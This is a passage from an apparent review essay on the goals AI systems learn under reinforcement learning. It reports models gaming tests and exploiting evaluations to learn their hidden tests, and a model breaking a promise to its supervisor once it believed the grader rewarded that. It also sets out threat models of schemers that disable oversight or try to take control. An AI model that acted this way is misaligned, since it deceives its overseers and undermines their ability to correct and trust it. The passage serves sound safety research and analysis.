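where logit R is ln(R/(1 − R)). Taking logits keeps the measure from flattening out when a model already uses one style nearly all the time.

The researchers applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

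They then tried a choice with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise, with the gap between them on the same logit scale:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
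|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87 per cent is close to the late model's rate before this fine-tuning, so its behaviour changed mainly because it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurements mostly identified the right target, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. In another experiment, a version of the same base model that had learned to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

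This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can move a model towards its grader's preferences and away from its developers'. It is much weaker evidence that the model values reward for its own sake, since the definition also covers a system that pleases the grader to protect some other aim. The result comes mostly from programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may follow its grader's preferences in those tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

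Reward-seeking would be harder to remove than a tendency to run right. Designers can add levels in which running right fails. But a reward-seeking system that predicts what the grader will reward does well in every case that designers add and grade correctly. Its regret is zero in all of them, so an adversary that searches for cases with regret finds none to train on.

### Motives that earn the same reward

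Researchers often have to infer a motive from behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe tests by METR, an evaluation organisation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. The exploits targeted the evaluation rather than the task, but more than one motive could explain them. A model's written reasoning can be ambiguous too. "This will get a higher reward" could be a loose way of saying "this is a better answer", an imitation of how AI systems talk in stories, a step towards some other goal, or a statement of the model's motive.

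The *behavioural selection model* organises the possibilities by following the consequences of an action. In a programming task, a network writes code, the tests pass, the grader gives a reward, and gradient descent strengthens whatever computations produced the code. Those computations then have more influence on what the system does in use. The model predicts that the computations in charge after training will tend to be the ones whose actions did most to secure that influence. They could do so with quite different aims:

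| Motive | Why it does well in training | What it might do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | It wants the reward | Look for anything that still counts as reward |
| Other *fitness-seekers* | They want to keep or gain influence over the system's behaviour, as an end in itself | Protect that influence |
| Schemer | It needs influence later for some long-term goal | Disable oversight, shape later models or try to take control |
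| Patchwork of proxies | It has many small aims, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that happen to earn reward | Carry on with the same habits |

Models with different motives behave alike if they all take the best-rewarded action and only one action is best. If the tests have a loophole, for example, they all exploit it. Training then selects for taking the best-rewarded action over the alternatives, but not for any of the motives over the others.

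What a model learned to pursue still affects which failures developers should expect. A model with a patchwork of learned behaviors that include cheating on tests will probably cheat on similar tests, but it is unlikely to invent an elaborate plan in an unfamiliar setting. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward.

An exact tie also requires every candidate to be equally skilled. A patchwork may miss a loophole unlike any earlier one, while a reward-seeker would look for it. Varied training might therefore favour a single general aim, much as it favoured a general feature for malice in fine-tuned language models. But a system that tries to do whatever task it receives also has a general aim, and it loses reward only where the grading is wrong.

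### Forecasts for more capable systems

Ngo and colleagues say that a system *plans towards internally represented goals* if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. They report some evidence that existing networks have the abilities this requires. One network, for example, learned to predict the results of its actions in a car-racing game although nobody had trained it to. They also expect some goals to generalise to situations well outside training. For example, InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed instructions in French.

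"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" assumes that, other things equal, a system is more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. It gives three ways an unwanted goal could correlate consistently with reward. Raters might make the same mistake across many tasks, so that being convincing earns more reward than being truthful. The system might learn a goal tied to the feedback process itself. Or it might learn to pursue something that merely accompanies success, as acquiring resources does in many kinds of work.

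This is a weaker version of the claim that a system learns what its reward tracked, since it describes only a tendency. It reasonably implies that training favours an aim that fits every task over one that fits half of them. It doesn't settle whether a system will learn to pursue the coin or the right-hand end, because both correlate equally with reward. Here Ngo and colleagues appeal to inductive bias, such as a preference for simple goals.

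Kokotajlo considers an imagined future system called Agent-3, which automates research engineering after training on a wide range of tasks. He and two colleagues estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in its behaviour:

| What Agent-3 might pursue | Kokotajlo | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals its developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers meant, even against what they wrote | 15% | 30% | 40% |
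| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, or generally useful things such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as ideas from its pretraining | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100 per cent because a system can have several goals. All three thought it at least 80 per cent likely that the system would pursue different goals in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to a company that has a charitable mission but maximises profit unless doing so would blatantly violate the mission.

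These are personal guesses, and the tenfold disagreement about reward suggests that the arguments don't yet settle much. But asking whether a system will pursue the reward or the task may be too simple, because all three forecasters think it could plausibly pursue a distorted version of the intended goal. For instance, developers might write "always be honest", and the system might adopt a loose reading of honesty that lets it finish more tasks.

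### Systems without a settled objective

All these forecasts assume there will be an objective to identify. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On a common definition, a mouse has the goal of getting cheese to the extent that assuming it is trying to get cheese predicts its moves. But in a maze with no cheese, every route serves that goal equally well, so random wandering looks the same as the best possible search.

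They also point out that one can always draw finer distinctions between goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat now or to secure a meal for later. Each description implies different behavior in mazes that nobody has built, and one can always add another condition. Examining the mouse's brain, or a network's activity, doesn't avoid the problem, because a researcher still has to decide which patterns count as having the goal.

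This is a good reason to doubt that a network's objective has exactly one correct description, but a weaker reason to stop comparing objectives. Designers can build levels where "reach the coin" and "go right" require different behaviour, and observe what the agent does. If two descriptions differ only in situations the agent will never meet, designers lose little by not choosing between them.

The more practical worry is that a system's goals may be unstable. Kokotajlo suggests that a system may have coherent goals in a normal range of situations and none outside it. He compares it to students who share values but disagree about strange moral puzzles, and who might each have answered differently after watching another film the night before. Such a system could act skilfully in a new situation while accidents determined what it aimed at. The fine-tuned language models whose answers changed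 with a few meaningless characters may be a mild case. Training would have fixed such a system's behaviour in familiar cases, but no hidden objective would determine its behaviour in the rest.

Some systems may also follow rules that aren't goals in the usual sense. For example, a system that keeps its promises isn't necessarily trying to increase the number of promises kept in the world. Commenters on *What goals will AIs have?*, a forum version of Kokotajlo's list, discuss whether "traits", "principles" or "virtues" would be a better word than "goals".

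### Goals that change after training

Even a system with a clear objective at the end of training might not keep it. The behavioural selection model leaves out what a system may conclude by thinking about its aims, and its proponents accept that this could be the main influence. A person can begin with ordinary ambitions, study moral philosophy and end up with an ideology that no one rewarded them for adopting. Kokotajlo lists moral reasoning as one route to goals that appear neither in the developers' instructions nor in the reward.

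The model also omits culture. People's motives depend heavily on what they learn from one another, and AI systems could influence each other in a similar way if they shared memories, exchanged messages over long periods or controlled their own further learning. This could happen even if their parameters were frozen, because a network's output also depends on its input. At present, the process is limited because errors tend to build up when agents work for a very long time.

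Training that continues during use could reverse some of these changes or add new ones. Kokotajlo imagines a system that must always serve humanity's best interests but spends most of its time on its company's research. If it decides that humanity would be better off with slower progress, it gets less research done. Training then pushes it back towards the conclusion that suits the company, though it would still describe its goal in the original words.

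Developers also intervene when they dislike a model's behavior, so the objective that training first produces may later change. This works best on faults that are easy to spot. Cheating on tests is often obvious and makes a product worse, so companies have good reason to remove it. A tendency to gather resources may look like competence, so it could survive many rounds of correction.
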